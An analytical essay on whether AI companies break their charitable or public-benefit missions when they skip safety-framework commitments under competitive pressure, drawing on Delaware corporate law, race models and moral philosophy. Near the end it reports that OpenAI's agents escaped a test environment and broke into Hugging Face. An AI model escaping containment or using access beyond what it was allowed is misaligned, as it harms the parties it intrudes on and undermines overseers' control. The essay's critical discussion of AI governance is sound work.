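# Competitive necessity as a mission-based defence of risky AI deployment

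## Missions, safety frameworks and the claim that a mission was breached

Some companies that build advanced AI have legally bound themselves to a purpose other than profit, usually some version of making the technology benefit humanity. They have also published policies that restrict which AI systems they may train or release. A conflict arises when a company breaks its policy and its directors defend the breach as serving that purpose.

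Under its policy, a hypothetical developer of this sort may not release a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software until an outside team has tested the filters that block requests for help with cyberattacks. It has built such a model, and the outside team needs three more weeks. Then a rival with looser controls ships a model of about the same ability. The board votes to release at once, without the test, though no one at the meeting knows whether the filters work. The directors justify this in the minutes by saying that waiting three weeks would send customers, and with them influence over how the industry behaves, to a less careful company, and that humanity would be worse off.

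The board has plainly broken the company's rule. Whether it has also acted against the company's purpose is much less plain.

### The framework and the mission

The rule in the example belongs to a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which AI capabilities are dangerous and which safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases models that have them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The commitments are conditional, so a developer can still build models with dangerous capabilities if the required safeguards are ready first. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

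A developer's mission is the charitable purpose or public benefit stated in its governing documents. A charitable purpose is the public good that a nonprofit exists to advance, and directors may use the nonprofit's assets only for that purpose, not to enrich anyone. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that is smarter than humans across the board) benefits all of humanity. A mission stated this briefly leaves open nearly all of a board's routine decisions, including when to release a model and with which filters.

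### Charities, ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

A charity has no owners, so its directors have only its purpose to serve. An ordinary company has stockholders, and its directors run it for their financial benefit. That duty constrains directors most when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, published by Boston 25 News. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to police a public square, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth.

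A public benefit corporation sits between the two. It is a for-profit company that also commits to a stated public benefit. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both take this form under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document. When control of an ordinary company changes hands, its directors must generally seek the best price reasonably available. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, has held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek the best price to the exclusion of the public benefit and the people affected, as Law360's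 *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains.

"Balance" is a loose word, and the statute attaches no weights to the three interests. The board in the example can therefore argue that the early release served humanity, and also count the customers it kept as a benefit to stockholders, which a charity's board could not treat as an end in itself. OpenAI's directors probably have less room to argue this way. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and her Californian counterpart negotiated conditions on the company's 2025 restructuring. Jennings says in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* that the conditions make safety and security the "first interest" of the organisations.

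The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* presents the attraction of a public benefit corporation as directors' freedom to favour public goals even at a cost to sales or profits. That freedom protects a board that waits the three weeks, but it does much less to restrain a board that won't.

### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026

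OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took its present form in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the two have the same mission, and the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Its control comes from special voting and governance rights rather than the size of its stake, which was 26% when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation was still in control in December 2026, when EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* reported on its finances.

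The Foundation also houses the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across both bodies. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the committee can halt a new AI system that it finds dangerous, or take time to resolve doubts about one. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has followed the restructuring, also reads the final terms as letting the nonprofit stop a model's release. It adds that only the nonprofit can hire the Group's directors, but that it shares the right to fire them. So if the developer in the example had OpenAI's structure, a committee could block the early release before anyone went to court.

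The Foundation would be unlikely to object to the early release if its directors had just voted for it as members of the Group's board. At the restructuring, every Foundation director sat on both boards except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee and attends the Group's meetings as a non-voting observer. One more was due to step down from the Group's board within a year, but most of the people supervising the business would still be the people running it.

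Anthropic is a single public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent, and it has been publicly listed since November 2026. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* calls it the first frontier AI company to go public, and Anthropic (2026) announced the close of the offering on 20 November. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with American securities regulators before selling shares, gives its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

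The Long-Term Benefit Trust and Anthropic's seven co-founders hold most of the power over the company's board. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company and to know about fields such as AI safety and national security. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

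The trust's majority on the board depends on a seventh director whom it cannot appoint or remove alone. According to Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors outright and the stockholders, in effect the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but a nominating committee of the board must consent to that person's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, will sit on it. Gadinis concludes that trustees who fall out with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority" of them.

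Anthropic intends its trust for something like the three-week case. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust can ensure that leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". But the trust works through appointments. It has no say in everyday decisions, as Gadinis points out, and a release could be over before the trustees had replaced anybody. The board's safety and risk committee is closer to the decision. KSL says the committee consisted in October 2026 of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

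NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic warns investors in the filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, even where that hurts shareholder value in the near term. A stockholder who complained about a three-week delay would therefore have a weak case. But the warning is not a promise to anyone else that Anthropic will hold back.

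Stronger guardians might not solve the problem either. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard paper on guardians of this kind, which uses the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the possibility that they harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they set out to do. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The board in the example would make much the same argument against anyone who had made it wait.

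### Why breaking a framework is not automatically breaking a mission

A company's mission sets its goal, and its directors choose the means of pursuing it, including any safety framework. Delaware law gives directors this role by default in every company. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's certificate provides otherwise. Choosing the means includes judging how much testing to require before a release and how far to fall behind a rival in the meantime.

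Suppose a charity runs a hospital, and its board has a policy that no ward may open with fewer than four nurses. During an epidemic, the board opens a ward with three. It has broken its policy, perhaps recklessly, but it is still treating the sick, and a court would probably not find that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. If the board instead emptied the wards and leased the building cheaply to a friend's casino, it would have abandoned that purpose, and a claimant could prove this without citing the nursing policy.

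The early release looks more like the understaffed ward than the casino, but the comparison is too favourable to the AI company. We can count the patients on the extra ward, but not what humanity gained from one company, rather than another, having a model on sale for those three weeks. Public benefit is much harder to measure than profit, and Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worries in Boston 25 News that people inside what she calls the Silicon Valley bubble are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask the right questions about how to measure it. Neither the directors nor a critic can show whether the release helped humanity, but in court the critic normally has to prove the case.

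A company could also act against its mission while following every line of its framework, for example because the framework had no rule for the danger that mattered. A framework breach is better treated as evidence of a mission breach. The framework records what the company thought safety required when it had no rival's launch to worry about, so a board that departs from it owes an explanation. The person suing still has to show that the explanation is poor, and the broken rule alone is not enough to show that.

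### Who can sue

A mission-breach claim is a legal claim that directors acted against the organisation's charitable purpose or stated public benefit. Such claims can be brought mainly by state attorneys general, who protect charitable purposes on the public's behalf, and by shareholders with a large enough stake in a public benefit corporation. Directors will defend themselves with the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors decided properly, and does not second-guess them, if they were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest.

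The public cannot sue as the beneficiary of the mission, even when the stated beneficiary is all of humanity. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), shareholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% of its shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

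The threshold for bringing the claim is far lower at Anthropic than at OpenAI Group. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day, and at that price a holder of some 20,600 shares would meet the $2 million threshold. OpenAI Group is not listed, so a claimant would need 2% of it, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation in WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, from June 2026. Microsoft and the Foundation both hold enough to sue, but Microsoft has little reason to complain about an early release, and the Foundation would be suing a board that consists largely of its own directors. If OpenAI Group lists its shares, which The Paypers expects in 2027 at the earliest, the $2 million threshold would apply there as well. Anthropic's trust seems unable to bring the claim alone, because it holds a single share with no economic rights.

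That leaves the attorneys general as the most likely outside claimants against OpenAI, which has a charity for them to protect. Jennings told Delaware Public Media that her office would monitor the company every quarter alongside California's, and said, "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to". Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state seldom intervenes at this level, and that when it does, it is usually over the business dealings of nonprofit hospitals. Anthropic has no charity at the top, so the claim there would fall mainly to shareholders. Musk sued OpenAI on a third basis, as a co-founder and early donor, to undo its conversion to a for-profit business. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

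If someone with the right to sue challenges the early release, the directors can offer two justifications. The competitive-necessity argument is that a risky step is justified because less careful rivals would otherwise take it or set the pace. The iterative-deployment argument is that releasing successive AI systems early and gradually makes the technology safer, because developers and society learn from their use. A director can make either argument while admitting that the board broke the framework, since both treat the breach as the way the board carried out the mission. It is unclear whether anyone can win a mission-breach claim if directors may always say that the risk served humanity.

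## The argument that less careful rivals would do it anyway

Anthropic gave the fullest statement of the competitive-necessity argument by any developer when it loosened its rules in February 2026. By its own account, earlier versions of its framework committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company drops that commitment because of a "collective action problem", in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out. It kept the passage almost word for word in July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

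The argument begins with the total risk from AI, which depends on what all developers do. The victim of a cyberattack doesn't care whose model the attacker used. It is hard to dispute, then, that a developer wanting to protect the public should want the total to be low and care about its own share only as part of that total.

The next premise is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards, others may carry on training and releasing systems without strong ones, because they have customers to win and each expects the rest to carry on too. The developers with the weakest protections would then "set the pace", as Anthropic puts it, presumably because competitors would have to match their speed.

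The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The strongest version of this premise is that some safety research needs the most capable models, which their builders can study more closely than outsiders can, and that rivals copy the habits of a company they are losing to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way this copying happens in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

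Anthropic does not state the premise that the developer making the argument is more careful than the rivals that would take its place if it held back. It acknowledges that the situation it was preparing for, in which rivals force it to act, "has not yet arisen", and it repeated this in July.

Outside researchers have found much of this argument persuasive. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

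### When the argument holds

Whether a risky release reduces total harm depends on five quantities. H_u is the expected harm from the careful developer's release, and H_r is the expected harm from the rival's. The probability that the rival releases is p if the careful developer holds back and p′ if the careful developer releases. B is the safety benefit of the careful developer staying influential.

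If we release, the world can expect harm of H_u + p′·H_r, less the benefit B. If we hold back, it can expect harm of p·H_r. Releasing is the better choice when

H_u < (p − p′)·H_r + B

The difference p − p′ measures displacement, the extent to which our release prevents the rival's instead of adding to it. Suppose our release would do 4 units of expected harm and the rival's would do 10, because the rival is less careful. Suppose also that the rival has a 90% chance of releasing if we hold back. The table shows how large B must be for different values of p′.

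| Chance the rival releases even if we do (p′) | Rival's harm that our release averts | B needed to justify our release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | None |
| 0.5 | 4 | More than 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | More than 3 |
| 0.9 | 0 | More than 4 |
| 1 | −1 | More than 5 |

If our release keeps the rival out of the market altogether, the argument holds even if B is zero, because 4 is less than 9. If the rival would still release 80% of the time, our release adds 4 units of harm and averts only 1, so the argument fails unless B exceeds 3.

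The more inevitable a rival's release is, the less our release displaces it, yet directors who defend a risky release tend to stress that inevitability. They can't claim both that nothing would stop the rival and that our release protects the world from it. If rivals would literally do it "anyway", p and p′ are the same, so the first term on the right disappears and the condition becomes H_u < B.

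The bottom row of the table, where our release makes the rival's more likely, is plausible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races to build artificial general intelligence makes its opponent more likely to race too, so each side is partly responsible for the danger it cites. The paper is responding to the view that a country should race because the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

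The directors have a good reply to the result in the row where p′ is 0.9. They can say that 4 is too high for H_u, which should count only marginal risk, the risk our release adds to what the world already faces from other developers' systems. A criminal who can already rent the rival's model to look for software flaws gains little from renting ours. If other systems already posed all the same risks, H_u would be close to zero and the release would need very little displacement or influence to justify it.

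The harm from misuse of our model may well overlap heavily with the harm that the rival's model would cause anyway. The overlap is smaller if our model has abilities that the rival's lacks, or if our filters fail on requests that the rival's would block, and only testing can show whether they do. For accidents, there may be little overlap, because losing control of our own system would be an additional accident, and the rival's system could still have one too.

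If there is little displacement or overlap, the case depends on B. This is the hardest term to check, because it consists of research not yet done and influence over people who may never admit they were influenced. The developer also makes the estimate itself and has strong reason to estimate high. Williams and Freund see a similar temptation in marginal risk, since a company allowed to proceed only if it adds little danger has an incentive to argue that it adds little even when that is untrue.

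B also has drawbacks. Amodei says that a leading company can do more to pull others upward, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate. Holding back can also bring influence. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to tackle the collective action problem. B should therefore be the influence we gain by releasing minus the influence we would have gained by waiting, which may not be positive.

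### Staying in the field and skipping a safeguard

Boards seldom face the choice discussed so far, between releasing and holding back for good. The board in the three-week case had to choose between releasing immediately and waiting three weeks for an outside test of its filters, and nobody at the meeting proposed to give up building AI.

The competitive-necessity argument therefore contains two claims that need different evidence. The general claim is that a careful developer must stay among the leaders in AI, and the specific claim is that it must skip a particular safeguard now to do so. Anthropic's introduction supports the general claim. It describes a developer that pauses development while others move forward, so a board that cites it to avoid a short test is applying it to a very different case.

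Every term in the inequality changes when the alternative is a delay. H_u is only the extra harm from releasing without the test, rather than the whole harm from our model, because the model comes out either way. In the example the rival has already shipped, so the most our early release can displace is three weeks' use of the rival's model by any customers we win over. H_r is then the harm those customers would have done or suffered in that time, which is probably small. B is the value of the influence we would lose by waiting three weeks, rather than the whole value of being an influential developer.

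The general claim can be true even when skipping the test is unjustified, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that testing the company's model and fixing the faults found would cut its expected harm from 4 units to 1, and that remaining a leading developer would bring 20 units of safety benefit over the next few years. The general claim is then true by a wide margin, since even the untested model is expected to do only 4 units of harm. But skipping the test adds 3 units of expected harm, and if a three-week delay would reduce the company's influence by 5%, avoiding that delay preserves only 1 unit of benefit. To justify the early release, the directors would have to show that the delay would reduce the company's influence by more than 15%.

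Sometimes they could show it. For example, a rival might be about to sign a contract that locks in a government for years, or a company might already have absorbed a dozen short delays and be falling steadily behind. The specific claim is also stronger when nobody yet knows how to build the safeguard. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to consider some of its earlier commitments prohibitively costly for one company to meet alone. Waiting for a safeguard of that kind could take years, and a delay that long is much the same as departure. This reasoning doesn't apply to a test that an outside team can finish in three weeks.

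Anthropic has itself delayed releases without leaving the field. Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models because, it said, its safety and security measures had to keep up with development. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to make choices that suited its mission, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. He also concedes that a company that isn't leading can still draw others towards better practices, though less powerfully. If he is right, a company's influence declines gradually as it falls behind, and a board can't treat every lost week as the end of that influence.

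### What race models add

The inequality treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. Economists and philosophers have also built models in which each developer chooses how careful to be, given what the others will do. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad to it as a disaster.

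The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s·e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

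s = μ/(e·n)

or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when μ is low, which means that cutting corners counts for more relative to skill.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn about capabilities. One might expect information to calm everybody down, but in this model it raises the danger. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the team in second place. It chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, because with any more caution the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. So a leader with a rival close behind takes very few precautions. Putting some values into the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

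| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. The third row shows that when enmity is low, full knowledge of rivals can, exceptionally, be safer than knowledge of one's own strength alone.

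All the teams in the model want to avoid a disaster and consider it equally bad. They cut their precautions only because another team might win. A director who complains of less careful rivals may therefore be describing carelessness caused by a race to which the director's own company contributes.

In the model, a company that exists to benefit humanity should have an enmity, e, close to zero, because a safe AI built by somebody else serves its purpose nearly as well as its own. With two teams and μ = 1, full safety is an equilibrium in the no-information case whenever e is 0.5 or less. A mission-bound board that reasons like a high-enmity team is treating the company's success as humanity's, unless it can explain why the rival's AI would be bad for people even if it worked safely. One possible explanation is that the rival is a dictatorship. One reason Amodei gives for not stopping development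 is the danger that authoritarian states build AI first.

More recent models disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can slow a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it can't once the race has started. His players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence first, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would ruin both. The loss from a catastrophe appears on both sides when a player compares deploying with waiting, so it cancels out. He even finds that a worse catastrophe widens the "suicide region", his term for the range of conditions in which rational players deploy although they expect to lose by it.

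Suppose both releases carry the same harm H, and the rival is certain to release if we wait (p = 1) and certain not to if we go first (p′ = 0). The inequality then becomes H < H + B, so any positive B satisfies it, however large H is. This result depends entirely on those two certainties, and a market in which several companies sell similar models is nothing like that. The players in Tan's model have no such justification either. Both deploy earlier than a planner acting for society would, because of the prize for winning. A board with a public mission would have to replace that prize with a benefit to the public.

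As Tan recounts, Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 by modelling the period before a race begins. If the harm from a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) outweighs the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable because neither side gains by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a similar case for countries considering a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country certain to win by racing would expect 0.85. Two evenly matched countries that both held off would expect 1 − W/2 each, which is better whenever W is below 0.3. So even a selfish country can prefer a moratorium if coming second isn't too bad.

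Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Of the two equilibria they examine, racing and pacing, only racing is possible when that risk is low. Both are possible at intermediate levels, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. Only pacing is possible when the risk is high.

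If the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research, two level firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together when that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, and α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. If profits grow by 20% a year under racing and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, the threshold is 10% a year. Profit-seeking firms could rationally race at any risk below that, though most people would be appalled by a 10% annual chance of disaster. But Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as a cost of disaster, and they note that firms which also considered social losses would find pacing easier to sustain. A mission is supposed to make directors consider those losses.

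In the pacing equilibrium, if the leader stops, the firm behind races only until it catches up, because it then has the same reason to stop. The competitive-necessity argument assumes that the rival would keep racing and overtake the leader. That could happen if the rival didn't believe in the danger, a case the model excludes by assuming that both firms have the same knowledge of it.

Here, knowing more about rivals supports restraint, which is the opposite of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. The two results are compatible because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to take risks, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other, so a firm that sees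 its rival pausing has grounds to keep pausing itself. AI companies release models every few months, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's setting. A board that acts on a guess about a rival's secret progress may be giving up restraint that better information would have supported.

### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

The board in the example assumed that its rival was less careful. The rival's board may think the same about the company, and both can be sincere. Safety is hard to measure, and developers focus on different parts of it. One may have stronger filters, and another may do more to protect its models from theft. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), even those who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Anthropic likewise concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

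Suppose two companies each estimate that their own release would do 4 units of harm and the other's would do 10, and each expects its own release to keep the other out. Both work through the inequality, find that 4 is less than 9, and release, so neither keeps the other out. If each release actually does 7 units of harm, the total is 14, whereas there would have been none had both waited. Each could have foreseen this by noticing that the other could make the same argument. The chance that a rival releases depends partly on whether its directors find the competitive-necessity argument convincing.

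Honest disagreement about risk also tends to favour the developer that most underestimates it. Suppose five developers with similar models each make a sincere estimate of the risk, and each releases if its own estimate is low enough. The one with the lowest estimate releases first, and that estimate is probably too low. The other four can then point to that developer as the less careful rival.

One of the developers that claim to be careful may well be the most careful, and then its unstated premise is true. But outsiders have little reason to believe the claim without evidence they can check. In the three-week case, the outside test of the filters would have supplied some of that evidence, but the board voted to skip it.

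### Whether it matters who does the harm

Suppose the directors are right that a rival would have done the same harm or worse. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether that makes it right to do the harm oneself.

Jonathan Glover set out the problem in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says that someone equally good would otherwise take the job. If we judge acts only by what they change, it is hard to see what the scientist has done wrong. Glover looks for an answer partly in side effects, such as the example the scientist sets to others. He also considers a principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that evil may come into the world, but not through me. A scientist who lives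 by this principle would refuse the job even if refusing changed nothing, but the obvious worry is that this protects only the scientist's conscience.

Glover treats tiny contributions to a large harm differently. He imagines a hundred bandits and a hundred villagers, each villager with a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, yet all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that we should divide the harm among the bandits and not round each share down to nothing. An AI developer that calls its marginal risk negligible faces the same objection if every other developer can say so too.

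The directors' case is closer to that of George, a chemist in Bernard Williams's 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George needs work, and an older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such research, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will push the work along faster. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on welfare, would tell George to take the job, since he would slow the research down and feed his family. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, or at least far from obviously right, because it makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and requires him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

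It isn't clear how much of this applies to companies, whose only convictions are the purposes in their founding documents. The wording of those purposes may matter. A mission to ensure that AI benefits humanity describes a result, which suits utilitarian reasoning, whereas "responsible development", the phrase in Anthropic's certificate, describes a way of acting. Directors with the second kind of mission have a harder time justifying irresponsible development as a way to stop others from developing AI more irresponsibly.

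George's situation differs from the board's in another way, which favours him. There is only one post, so if he takes it, the zealous chemist can't. That makes p 1 and p′ 0, and displacement is complete. William MacAskill relied on the same feature of job vacancies in 2014, when he argued that it can be right to take a morally controversial job in order to give the salary away. A model release doesn't fill a vacancy, because two companies can sell similar models at once and usually do. So someone who thinks George should take the job can still think the board should wait.

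In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejects the idea that only the effects of one's own act count. He describes two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, where either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, and that the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Two developers fit this description well if each releases because the other is about to, since nobody would have been harmed if both had waited.

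Parfit also has a case that helps the directors. Somebody has already poisoned a man, who will die painfully within minutes. A bystander can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks the bystander should do it. The poisoner is to blame for the death, and the bystander has saved somebody else without making anything worse for the man. A developer whose rival has already released a dangerous model may see itself as the bystander. The comparison holds only if the developer had no part in provoking the rival, adds almost nothing to the danger, and does some real good that it could not have done by waiting three weeks.

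Frank Jackson replied to Parfit in 1997 that the two shooters act wrongly as a pair, but that this doesn't mean either acts wrongly alone. On his view, two boards that each released because of the other could both be blameless even though the industry as a whole did something terrible. Shelly Kagan gave a different reply in 2011, for harms that build up from many people's acts. He argued that at some point one act must make things worse, and since nobody knows in advance whose it will be, everyone who contributes has some chance of causing the harm. A board that can't tell whether its release will be the one that makes things worse would then have to count that chance in H_u.

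If Jackson is right, blaming individual boards is misguided, and the remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Anthropic similarly writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments.

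## What happens when one developer holds back

Directors who defend a risky release make ethical arguments, but they also claim that rivals will quickly fill any gap the company leaves and that a company which waits loses its influence over the industry. Evidence from 2026 bears on both of these factual claims, and the answer is quite different for a delay of three weeks than for a delay of a year.

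### How close the field is

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from more than 50 tests into one capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led in turn, for a median of about seven weeks.

The board in the three-week case could argue that if a typical leader gets seven weeks at the top, waiting for the test could use up nearly half of that time. But Epoch tracks models rather than companies, and a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led consecutively for a total of 194 days. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the two scores are too close to separate with confidence.

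Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate of how much AI models improve in three weeks. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to about 161 in April 2026 with GPT-5.5 Pro, a rate of roughly 16 points a year. At that rate, three weeks of progress is less than one point, much smaller than the roughly 12-point range of uncertainty around GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

A year matters much more, as a comparison with open-weight models shows. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download it, run it and try to strip out its safeguards. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 8 points and by four months on average, or six months on a stricter test of catching up. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers sometimes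 keep their best models to themselves. Even so, a company that stopped improving its models for a year would fall about 16 points behind the leaders and well behind the best open-weight models. Few rivals seem likely to copy its habits after that, which supports the general claim that a careful developer must stay among the leaders.

Directors who cite Chinese competition have more time than they may suggest. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. In cyberattack skill, which worried the board in the example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in October 2026. A three-week test would end long before a downloadable equivalent arrived.

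With several companies this close together, one company's release probably prevents few releases by the others, because each will launch a comparable model whether or not another has gone first.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own work in the second half of 2026, which is close to a test of what a developer loses by holding back.

OpenAI's first stoppage followed the July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks it also suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models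 it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

Anthropic held back at around the same time. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

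Both companies that held back remained ahead of every other developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced its new flagship model on 3 September. A day later, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta third among developers. Perhaps OpenAI would have come first without its pause.

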